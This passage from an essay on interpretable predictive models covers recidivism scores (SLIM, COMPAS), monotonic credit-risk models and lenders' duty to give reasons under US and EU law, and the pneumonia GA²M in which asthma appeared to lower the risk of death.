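| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 | – |
| First confined at 18 to 24 | – | 0.15 |
| Prior arrest for a property offence | – | 0.09 |
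| Prior arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 | 0.05 |
| No prior arrests | −1 | – |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | −0.20 |
| Predict arrest if the total is above | 1 | 0.31 |
| TPR on test prisoners | 76.6% | 70.9% |
| FPR on test prisoners | 44.5% | 43.8% |

Both let a reader see the direction and size of each input's effect, though few people would want to add up the Lasso points in their heads. The Lasso model's predictions depend only on whether someone has at least five prior arrests. People with fewer than five can score at most 0.29, and those with five or more score at least 0.43, so the other four lines never change a prediction. A reader who looked only at the list of weights could easily miss this.

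Zeng and colleagues summarise the SLIM score by saying that a prisoner is likely to be rearrested if he is young or has at least five prior arrests, and unlikely to be if he is 40 or over or has no prior arrests. As with the apnea score, the verbal summary is less exact than the points. For example, it doesn't settle the case of a man of 45 with six prior arrests. He has 2 − 1 = 1 point and is not flagged, unless one of those arrests was for a misdemeanour, in which case he has 2 points and is flagged.

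The third model is a CART decision tree, with a TPR of 79.1% and an FPR of 47.9%. A tree needs no arithmetic, but Zeng and colleagues point out that its branches make the influence of a single input hard to judge. In this tree, the effect of age depends on how many prior arrests a person has. They seem to have misjudged an input themselves, by swapping two branches in their description of the tree. They write that it flags everyone under 40 with fewer than five prior arrests, but only about 43% of prisoners with so few prior arrests were arrested again, compared with 70% of those with five or more.

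They conclude that interpretability depends on the domain, and that people in some fields prefer logical models such as trees, while people in other fields prefer linear models. They did not ask judges or parole officers which kind they would choose.

### Five points off for misconduct in prison

The SLIM score for domestic violence is just as short, but its readers may find it hard to believe. It gives 4 points for a prior arrest for a misdemeanour, 3 for a felony, 2 for domestic violence, and 1 for a first confinement between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts 5 points for a record of misconduct in prison and predicts an arrest if the total is above 3.

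If two men each have prior arrests for a misdemeanour and a felony, the score gives 7 points to the one who kept the prison rules and 2 to the one who broke them, and flags only the first. It flags a man with a misconduct record only if he has prior arrests for a misdemeanour, a felony and domestic violence. Yet the SLIM score for general violence, such as robbery and assault, adds 3 points for a misconduct record.

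The subtraction reflects a pattern in the data. Overall, 3.5% of the prisoners had a new arrest for domestic violence. The rate was only about 1% among the 24% with a misconduct record, which implies about 4.3% among the rest. Because this large group had less than a quarter of the others' risk, a method designed only to reduce errors will subtract points for misconduct. For general violence, the rate was 20% among people with a misconduct record and 19.1% overall, so misconduct alone barely predicts it, and the 3 points depend on what else is in the score. Lasso and ridge regression, which could use all 48 inputs, also gave misconduct their largest negative weight for domestic violence, so the negative sign is not a side effect of SLIM's whole numbers or its limit of eight terms.

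None of this explains why people who break prison rules would be less likely to commit domestic violence. The pattern may come from record-keeping. The categories of violence do not overlap, so an assault that one state records as domestic violence may count as general violence in another. If the states with the fullest misconduct records rarely use the domestic category, misconduct will appear to lower the risk of domestic violence.

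A parole officer would have good reason to reject this score even if the pattern were real, because prisoners who knew how it was calculated could lower their scores by misbehaving. A sign constraint that kept the points for misconduct at zero or above would remove that incentive. But it would also hide the negative sign, which may indicate faulty records. It is safer to fit the model without the constraint first, investigate anything that looks wrong, and then decide whether to constrain the input or drop it.

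### How much accuracy the readable scores lose

The table below gives each method's AUC on the test prisoners, which is the area under its ROC curve:

| Arrest for | Prisoners with such an arrest | SLIM | Lasso, any size | Boosting | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
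| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

For five of the six outcomes, SLIM's AUC is within 0.02 of the best in the table. CART, which many people would also call interpretable, does far worse on every outcome except general arrest. On the rarest outcomes, it nearly always predicted that nobody would be arrested. A readable form therefore doesn't determine a model's accuracy, which depends a lot on how well the method searches for a model.

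Fatal violence is the exception for SLIM, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.70 for boosting. The size limit probably explains much of the gap, since Lasso reached only 0.60 when it was also limited to eight terms. These figures are uncertain because the test group contained only about 80 people with such an arrest. On held-out parts of the training data, Zeng and colleagues found average AUCs of 0.65 for SLIM and 0.67 for boosting. Neither method would be much use to a court. The published SLIM score flags 35.5% of people who are not arrested for a killing, and only about one in 90 of the people it flags is arrested for one.

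Zeng and colleagues attribute the near-ties on general arrest to the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Some of the nearly equal models may be simple. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states the idea formally. Let *H* be all the models a modeller could choose, L(*h*) the loss of model *h*, and *h*\* the model with the lowest loss. The set of accurate models is

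*A* = {*h* in *H* : L(*h*) ≤ L(*h*\*) + ε}

where ε is the extra loss that the modeller considers negligible. Drawing on Dziugaite and colleagues, Fazelpour treats a demand for interpretability as a restriction to a smaller set *C*, which corresponds to the feasible set in an integer program. Bertsimas and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of interpretability:

price = (lowest loss in *C*) − L(*h*\*)

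If *A* and *C* overlap, restricting the choice to models in *C* raises the loss by at most ε. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the AUC and ε is 0.02. Then SLIM's scores for general arrest are accurate enough to belong to *A*, but its scores for fatal violence are not. A longer search or better inputs might still produce a readable model of fatal violence that is accurate enough.

On this definition, interpretability has no fixed effect on accuracy, because *C* depends on the audience. A parole board that accepts eight terms gives up less accuracy than one that wants three, and a board that also rules out negative points for misconduct may give up more. The Rashomon effect also matters to the people scored. Zeng and colleagues consider the SLIM and Lasso models similarly accurate, but only the SLIM score flags a 22-year-old man with two prior arrests, so whoever chooses between the models unknowingly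 decides whether he is flagged.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, at least for data whose inputs have a clear meaning, mainly because modellers can improve a model they understand. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains.

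A later study supports the claim for recidivism. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*, tested several methods on about 2,000 records from Broward County, Florida, and 250,000 from Kentucky. On all the outcomes, the best interpretable models came within 2.6 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) of the best black boxes, but they were fairly large. One for Kentucky adds up 28 terms based on 14 inputs, and another method needs an interactive screen with a chart for each input. RiskSLIM's table for Kentucky has only three lines, all about the number of prior arrests, but it was slightly less accurate than the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a public score already in use there. A court that wants a score to fit on a card may still have to give up some accuracy.

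### Accuracy in a test and accuracy in use

Fazelpour argues that even if an interpretable model is less accurate in tests, a hospital or court that uses it does not necessarily give up correct decisions for the sake of openness, although many philosophers and policy writers assume this conflict between values. A model's effect depends on whether its measured properties are valid and relevant to the goal, how it combines with the people and procedures around it, and how conditions change over time. A model that does slightly worse in a test may therefore lead to decisions that are both more accurate and easier to understand.

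Recidivism scores provide examples of all three. The models of Zeng and colleagues predict arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on who commits crimes, so a model that predicts arrests slightly less well may not predict crime any less well. Judges also have to combine a score with other facts. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial score that many American courts and parole boards use, ignores how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. They could see such an omission at once in a short public score.

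Conditions also differ from place to place. When Wang and colleagues applied interpretable models trained in Broward County to general recidivism in Kentucky, the AUC was 4.6 to 12 points lower than for models trained in Kentucky. These losses are much larger than the gaps between the best interpretable models and the black boxes. They are also a reason not to use scores from 1994 today.

Form-filling mistakes may be the best reason to accept a small loss in test accuracy in exchange for a shorter form. COMPAS draws on up to 137 answers, according to *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). If 1% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 75% of forms with 137 answers will contain a mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five. A mistake in a short score can still do great harm, because each answer counts for more. Rudin,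 Wang and Coker describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple score. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial.

### What Glenn Rodríguez needed

In 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he found a wrong answer on his form. But the company that makes COMPAS keeps the weights secret, so he could not explain what difference the error made or persuade anyone to correct it. The board granted him parole the next year with the same score.

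Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) adds that a prison official had ticked "yes" where the answer was "no". In this account, Rodríguez did show that the error mattered, by comparing his form with that of a prisoner who differed from him on a single question. Few prisoners could find such a match. The secrecy was not unusual, since developers often refuse to tell defendants how their tools work, a practice Wexler examines in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*.

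Rudin, Wang and Coker conclude that a defendant must see both the answers on a form and how they produce the score. With a SLIM score, Rodríguez could have crossed out the wrong answer and added up the points again, but he would still have needed an official with a duty to accept the correction, which no constraint on a model can provide. Being able to check the sum also doesn't make the score reasonable. If a prisoner cleared himself of a false misconduct record, his SLIM score for general violence would fall by 3 points, but his score for domestic violence would rise by 5.

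### Judges, defendants and the public

A judge needs a score that is quick to use and makes the right kind of error for the decision. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* says that judges, lawyers and clerks must be able to understand how a tool reaches its predictions and how uncertain those predictions are. It also calls for independent researchers and advocates to review the tools and their data. Such review is closer to what the public needs.

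Short scores make such reviews easier. For example, the five-line SLIM score for sexual violence can flag only people with a prior arrest for a sexual offence. One table in the paper by Zeng and colleagues shows that 3% of prisoners have such an arrest, but the score's reported false positive rate is 17.7%. Anyone who has the score can work out that these figures cannot both be right.

Public demands can be harder to meet than they look. Leaving race out of a model's inputs is simple, and Zeng and colleagues found that adding it barely changed the AUC of most methods. But they could also predict a prisoner's race fairly well from the other inputs, so a score that omits race can still treat racial groups differently. Rudin, Wang and Coker show this with a rule that uses only age and predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. In Broward County, the rule's false positive rate was about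 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, who were older on average. Rudin and colleagues do not settle whether the rule is fair, but they argue that people can debate it more easily than a secret formula.

The people scored have different interests. An advocate for older prisoners, quoted in Prison Legal News' *If the Risk is Low, Let Them Go*, welcomed COMPAS despite its faults because older people get low scores. A young prisoner with the same record as an older one would have reason to object. When there are several good models to choose from (the Rashomon effect), the choice can favour one prisoner over the other, and normally neither has a say in it.

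### How binding a score is

Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, studied transcripts of New York parole interviews and found that the board denied some people parole despite low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the interviews, it denied parole at least partly because of the original crime, which a prisoner can never change. San Quentin News reports in *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* that there were 168 transcripts and that most of the people denied parole had low scores, so making COMPAS more readable would have done little for them.

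Judges can also disregard scores or use them in different ways. *Judging Risk* finds that judges in Virginia sometimes fail to use the advisory risk scores available to them. Wang and colleagues report that the Arnold score seemed to widen the gap in pretrial release between white and Black defendants in Kentucky. Within each county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants gained more overall.

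At the other extreme, ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) describes a Louisiana law under which a risk score alone keeps thousands of prisoners from a chance at early release. Before his hearing, Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The score rated him a moderate risk, which made him ineligible for parole. ProPublica found that the score relies on factors prisoners cannot change, so even reading it in full would not have shown Alexander anything he could improve.

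## Credit decisions: constraints set by law, lenders and applicants

When a lender in the United States refuses someone credit, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Glenn Rodríguez had no such right when he questioned his COMPAS score. Because lenders have this duty, they have to plan how they will explain a model before they use it, and at least three audiences will judge the result.

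The applicant wants a true reason for the refusal, preferably one they can act on before applying again. The lender's staff have to defend the refusal to the applicant and to their own auditors, which is hard if the model lowers people's scores for paying on time. A regulator needs to check, across many refusals, whether the stated reasons are the ones the model used and whether the lender treats applicants lawfully.

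### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces credit scores, publicly challenged researchers to build an explainable model of the risk that a borrower will default. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes, each with 23 inputs from credit bureaus. The model had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments in the first two years. For several inputs, FICO also asked that the predicted risk only rise or only fall as the input increased.

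Most entrants built a black box and then explained it, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) submitted a model whose whole calculation anyone could follow, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They pointed out that FICO had asked for explanations, not necessarily for an open model, and that a company might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". They suspected that their entry served FICO's customers better than it served FICO. It still won the FICO Recognition Award, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model more fully.

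Their two-layer additive risk model follows the structure of traditional credit scores, which combine separate marks for matters such as payment history and amounts owed. The researchers sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four inputs each. One subscale covers the length of a person's credit history, for example, and combines the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age of all accounts. Each subscale *k* is a small model with its own probability of default:

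rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σₚ fₚ(xₚ))

Here fₚ(xₚ) is the number of points for input *p*, bₖ is a constant, and σ converts a total into a probability, as in RiskSLIM. The second layer combines the ten probabilities with weights αₖ:

r = σ(b + Σₖ αₖrₖ)

A loan officer can check the ten subscale risks first, then examine the details of only those that seem odd. The model is far from sparse, which may be an advantage in lending. A rival entry by Dash and colleagues used a few short yes-or-no rules. Chen and colleagues object that applicants might resent a decision that ignores most of their credit history, and that loan officers usually want a probability.

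### How the model enforces monotonicity

One input, the external risk estimate, summarises other risk markers, and a higher value should mean a lower risk of default. The model gives points for it in steps:

| Condition | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Estimate below 64 | 0.782 |
| Estimate below 71 | 0.748 |
| Estimate below 76 | 0.595 |
| Estimate below 81 | 0.768 |
| Any estimate on record | −1.094 |

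Someone with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 1.799 points. Someone with 73 meets the last three and gets 0.269, and someone with 85 gets −1.094. As the estimate rises, a person may stop meeting some conditions but never starts meeting new ones. The training problem requires the points for the first four conditions to be zero or more, so a higher estimate can never add risk. The points for the last condition can be negative because they apply to everyone who has an estimate.

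In a linear score, a sign constraint fixes the direction of a single straight line. Here the constraint applies to every step, so as the input increases, the risk can fall steeply, slowly or not at all, but it can never rise. For an input that should increase risk, such as the share of a credit limit in use, the modeller reverses the inequalities. The weights αₖ must also be zero or more, so that a higher risk on one subscale cannot lower the final risk.

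The guarantee does not cover the dataset's three special codes for missing values, because the points for these codes have no sign constraint. Two of the codes give 0 points for the external risk estimate, so the model would rate a person with either code as riskier after they received a first estimate of 70, which gives 1.017 points. One code can mean that a person has never been late with a payment, and nothing in the training problem prevents the model from rating that person as riskier than someone who was late three years ago.

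Monotonicity also applies to one input at a time, but a single action can change several inputs. An applicant who opens a new account to build a credit record also lowers the average age of their accounts, which counts against them.

### A better payment record that lowers the score

Suppose a lender has records of 350 past borrowers and scores applicants using only the time since their last missed payment. The score is the predicted chance of repayment, in percent, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 75.

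| Months since last missed payment | Borrowers | Defaults | Unconstrained score | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 200 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 to 23 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 76.7 |
| 24 or more | 50 | 15 | 70 | 76.7 |

Both models have the form

log-odds of default = β₀ + β₁·[under 12 months] + β₂·[under 24 months]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without constraints, the best fit is β₀ = −0.85, β₁ = 0.98 and β₂ = −0.54, which reproduces the default rate in each group. The negative β₂ means that a more recent missed payment can make a borrower look safer. An applicant who last missed a payment 23 months ago scores 80. If the same person pays on time for one more month, the score drops to 70 and the lender refuses the loan.

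If β₁ and β₂ cannot be negative, the best available β₂ is 0. The model then treats the last two groups as one, in which 35 of 150 borrowers defaulted, and gives both a score of 76.7. The extra month of good payments therefore no longer lowers the score.

The constraint may also make the predictions more accurate. If the true default rate in the last group were 20%, like that of the group before it, a sample of 50 would still contain 15 or more defaults about 6% of the time. But if the true rate is 30%, the constrained model underestimates the risk by nearly seven percentage points, and the lender will lose money on that group. The lender might still want the constraint as a promise to customers that paying on time will never count against them. This justification doesn't depend on a belief about how borrowers behave, so evidence about default rates cannot refute it.

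### What the constraints cost

Chen and colleagues compared their model with standard methods in ten rounds of training and testing, as in the apnea project. Every model in this table used the same stepped inputs:

| Model | Guarantees monotonicity | Accuracy on test records | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| The same without subscales | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
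| Logistic regression | No | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | No | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The constrained model had the highest AUC, but its lead over the next few methods was tiny compared with the variation between test groups (a standard deviation of about 0.025). The constraints therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on these data. The steps made more difference than the choice of method, and XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.782 when it used the original inputs instead. The subscales added almost no accuracy, so the reason to use them is that they make the model easier to read.

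About half of the borrowers in FICO's data defaulted, which makes them an unusual group. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) offers broader evidence by comparing boosted trees trained with and without monotonicity constraints on five other credit datasets. The constraints reduced the AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. A 2.9% reduction would lower an AUC of 0.80 by 0.023. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and was greatest on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs.

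Boosted trees also show that monotonicity does not make a model readable. The software enforces monotonicity mainly by rejecting any branch that would move the prediction the wrong way and by limiting the values at the ends of branches, but the model can still be a sum of hundreds of trees. The lender's staff could truthfully tell an applicant that paying on time never hurts their score, yet be unable to explain how the model reached a particular score.

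### From a prediction to four reasons

To explain a refusal, Chen and colleagues take the two subscales that add most to the final risk, and then the two conditions that add most within each. Their first demonstration case has a predicted risk of 95.2%. Late payments contribute 1.973 points and the length of credit history 1.947, which leads to these reasons:

1. The worst late payment on public record in the past 12 months has a code of 6 or less.
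2. The person has paid on time on no more than 95% of accounts.
3. The average age of the accounts is 48 months or less.
4. The average age of the accounts is 69 months or less.

These reasons match the calculation exactly, but an applicant could not use them as written. The fourth adds nothing to the third. The first seems favorable because a reader would expect a low number to mean less serious lateness. In this coding, however, lower numbers raise the predicted risk. A lender's own analysts could read the list easily, but the lender would have to rewrite it for applicants.

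The display also gives a summary rule. For one applicant, the rule is that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data who have an external risk estimate of 63 or less and use at least 73% of their credit limits. An algorithm searches for short rules that have no exceptions among the past cases, and the rules use about three inputs on average. The display also lists the five most similar past borrowers. In the published example, the model predicted default for all five, but one of them had not fallen 90 days behind. A loan officer can see from this that the prediction can be wrong.

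### What American law requires

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons must be specific. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is "insufficient", according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application and give every principal reason, although more than four are unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

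The notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" rather than "length of residence too short". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The law therefore entitles applicants to know which factors counted against them, but it doesn't require that they or anyone else be able to follow the model.

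It also does not require a constrained model. The CFPB describes two methods of choosing reasons and accepts others that produce substantially similar results. The two described methods pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

Chen and colleagues' ranking could fail that test, because it ranks contributions by size without comparing them with other applicants' contributions. Suppose the length of credit history adds 1.9 points of risk for a refused applicant and 1.8 for a typical person who only just passed, while card debt adds 1.2 and 0.3 respectively. The ranking puts credit history first, but the two differ mainly in card debt. In an additive model, the lender can correct this by subtracting the average contributions for people who only just passed. With a black box, the lender must first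 decide how to divide the prediction among the inputs, for example with the Shapley values used in Zurich, and different methods can produce different reasons.

There is now less federal guidance on this. The CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022, and in a 2023 circular it told lenders that use artificial intelligence not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those reasons were specific and accurate. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when this would reduce the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The notice did not change Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

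The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on 21 July and made three changes, none of which concerns notices of refusal. The most important for modellers removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Lenders now have less reason under Regulation B to constrain differences in refusal rates between groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the changes in court on 29 October.

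Bank supervisors have also loosened their approach. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Supervisors will not criticize banks for not following the new guidance, according to a statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

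NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint about a separate AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The campaign group Better Markets says the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons whatever model they use, so the gap is more in how closely supervisors check compliance than in the duty itself.

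From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will go further on one point by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help an applicant in Rodríguez's position find a wrong answer, though not necessarily work out how much it mattered.

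### The European Court's ruling on explanations

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that implied very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of other scores so that she could check the result.

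The EU Court of Justice decided otherwise in February 2025. It held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible to the person concerned, who needs it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the model does not excuse a failure to explain it. The court added that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

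This right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling, a credit score counts as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the duty applies to the credit agency even though another company refused the contract.

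The ruling also separates what the applicant may see from what an official may see. If a company considers part of the information a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant receives. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

European law, like American law, does not require a constrained model. A lender that handed over the points for all 23 inputs of the FICO challenge model might break the rule, because few applicants would find them concise. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the model, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how its real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK.

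A post-hoc explanation can describe how different data would have changed the result. It can be accurate for any model, because the lender can change the data and run the model again, but it may not make sense. In the example of the 350 borrowers, the unconstrained model refuses someone who last missed a payment 24 months ago. The lender could truthfully explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed a payment more recently. This explanation is useless as advice, though it would give the applicant strong grounds for a complaint. Such an explanation cannot arise from the constrained model.

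### Whether lenders should settle for post-hoc explanations

Post-hoc explanations preserve the model's accuracy, serve several audiences and let a lender keep its formula secret from competitors. They also let the lender change the model without changing the form of its letters to applicants. Both legal systems allow post-hoc explanations as long as they are accurate.

Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, reply that such explanations may not match the model. Even a true explanation may leave out something important. It may also fail to distinguish between applicants, as when a lender refuses one person for having "too many accounts open" but accepts another with the same number.

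Their 2021 account adds an example of messages about a credit score. One is praise for using little credit, and another is a warning that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The two are compatible, since a person could open more accounts and still use little of the available credit. But the reader cannot tell which factor matters more, or whether opening an account would raise the score.

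The complaint about "too many accounts" applies to additive models too. Some people whose accounts average 48 months old or less will still get a loan because the rest of their record is good. The summary rules have no such exceptions among past borrowers, but the next applicant may be one. With any model, a list of four reasons drawn from 23 inputs is incomplete.

The main advantage of the additive model is that people can check the lender's list of reasons. An examiner with the table of points can see in a few minutes whether the lender's letter names the largest contributions to the score. With a black box, the examiner has to change the applicant's data and rerun the model many times, and learns only the effects of the changes tried.

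Applicants benefit from this directly only if the lender publishes the points, and Chen and colleagues concede that companies usually have little business reason to do so. But a lender can keep an additive model's points as secret as a black box's workings and still let its own staff and the regulator check every letter. On FICO's data, the additive model would have been no less accurate, so neither secrecy nor accuracy is a good reason to choose the black box there.

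## A pneumonia risk model whose errors doctors could see and correct

On FICO's data, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. Researchers in the mid-1990s believed they had to choose between readability and accuracy. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They considered the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

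Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why. The project had also tried a method that learns short rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept patients with asthma alive.

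The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input and retraining, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

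### A model made of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM replaces the weights of a linear model with curves, one for each input, and adds up the results. The risk can therefore stay flat until the age of 50 and rise steeply after 66. Their version, called GA²M, also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

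log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the curve for input *j*, and fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map for inputs *i* and *j*. The map for age and cancer, for example, shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. People can read both kinds of term as pictures, but not a term that combined five inputs.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and 46 inputs from medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The training procedure fits the single curves first. It then ranks the 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explain what the curves miss, and here it kept ten, which makes 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest:

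| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| GA²M | 0.858 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The differences are small. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the earlier neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with the GA²M.

### Requirements that nobody had listed

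The GA²M learned to associate asthma with lower risk, as every earlier model had, and anyone who looked at the asthma graph could see this. The other graphs contained surprises that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86 and fell after 100. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0.

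The cases in earlier sections began with a list of requirements. A doctor who went through the 46 inputs here might well have asked for a sign constraint on asthma, as the sleep physicians did for hypertension. Anyone would have been much less likely to ask in advance for a curve without a jump at 86, or to think about how to treat a heart rate of 80. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that experts often cannot fully state the constraints their problem requires, but recognise a flaw when they see it. Rudin and colleagues therefore advise modellers to produce many models that meet the known requirements, have experts choose among them, and use the experts' reasons to refine the requirements.

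Larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but its 4,456 terms were too many for anyone to check one by one. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, using several measures. One measure, the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, would help catch a dangerous term that affects few people.

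### Editing, removing and constraining a term

A doctor who dislikes the asthma term can change the graph, remove the input or ask for a constraint. These sound alike but can produce different models, because inputs are correlated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 80 of them wheeze, compared with 90 of the other 900. Under the usual care, 5% of the patients with asthma die and 11% of the others, whether or not they wheeze. An additive model with these two inputs would then predict the following risks:

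| Change to the model | Asthma and wheezing | Wheezing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Delete the asthma term after training | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Raise the asthma score to the level for no asthma | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Remove the asthma input and retrain | 8.2% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Retrain so that asthma cannot lower the risk | 8.2% | 8.2% | 10.9% |

In the last two rows, the training procedure uses wheezing as a substitute for asthma. The model still predicts below-average risk for wheezing patients with asthma, and now does so for wheezing patients without asthma too. It satisfies the sign constraint the doctor asked for, but much of the danger remains. The modeller would also have to constrain wheezing and any other input that could substitute for asthma. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining will change the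 graphs of correlated inputs.

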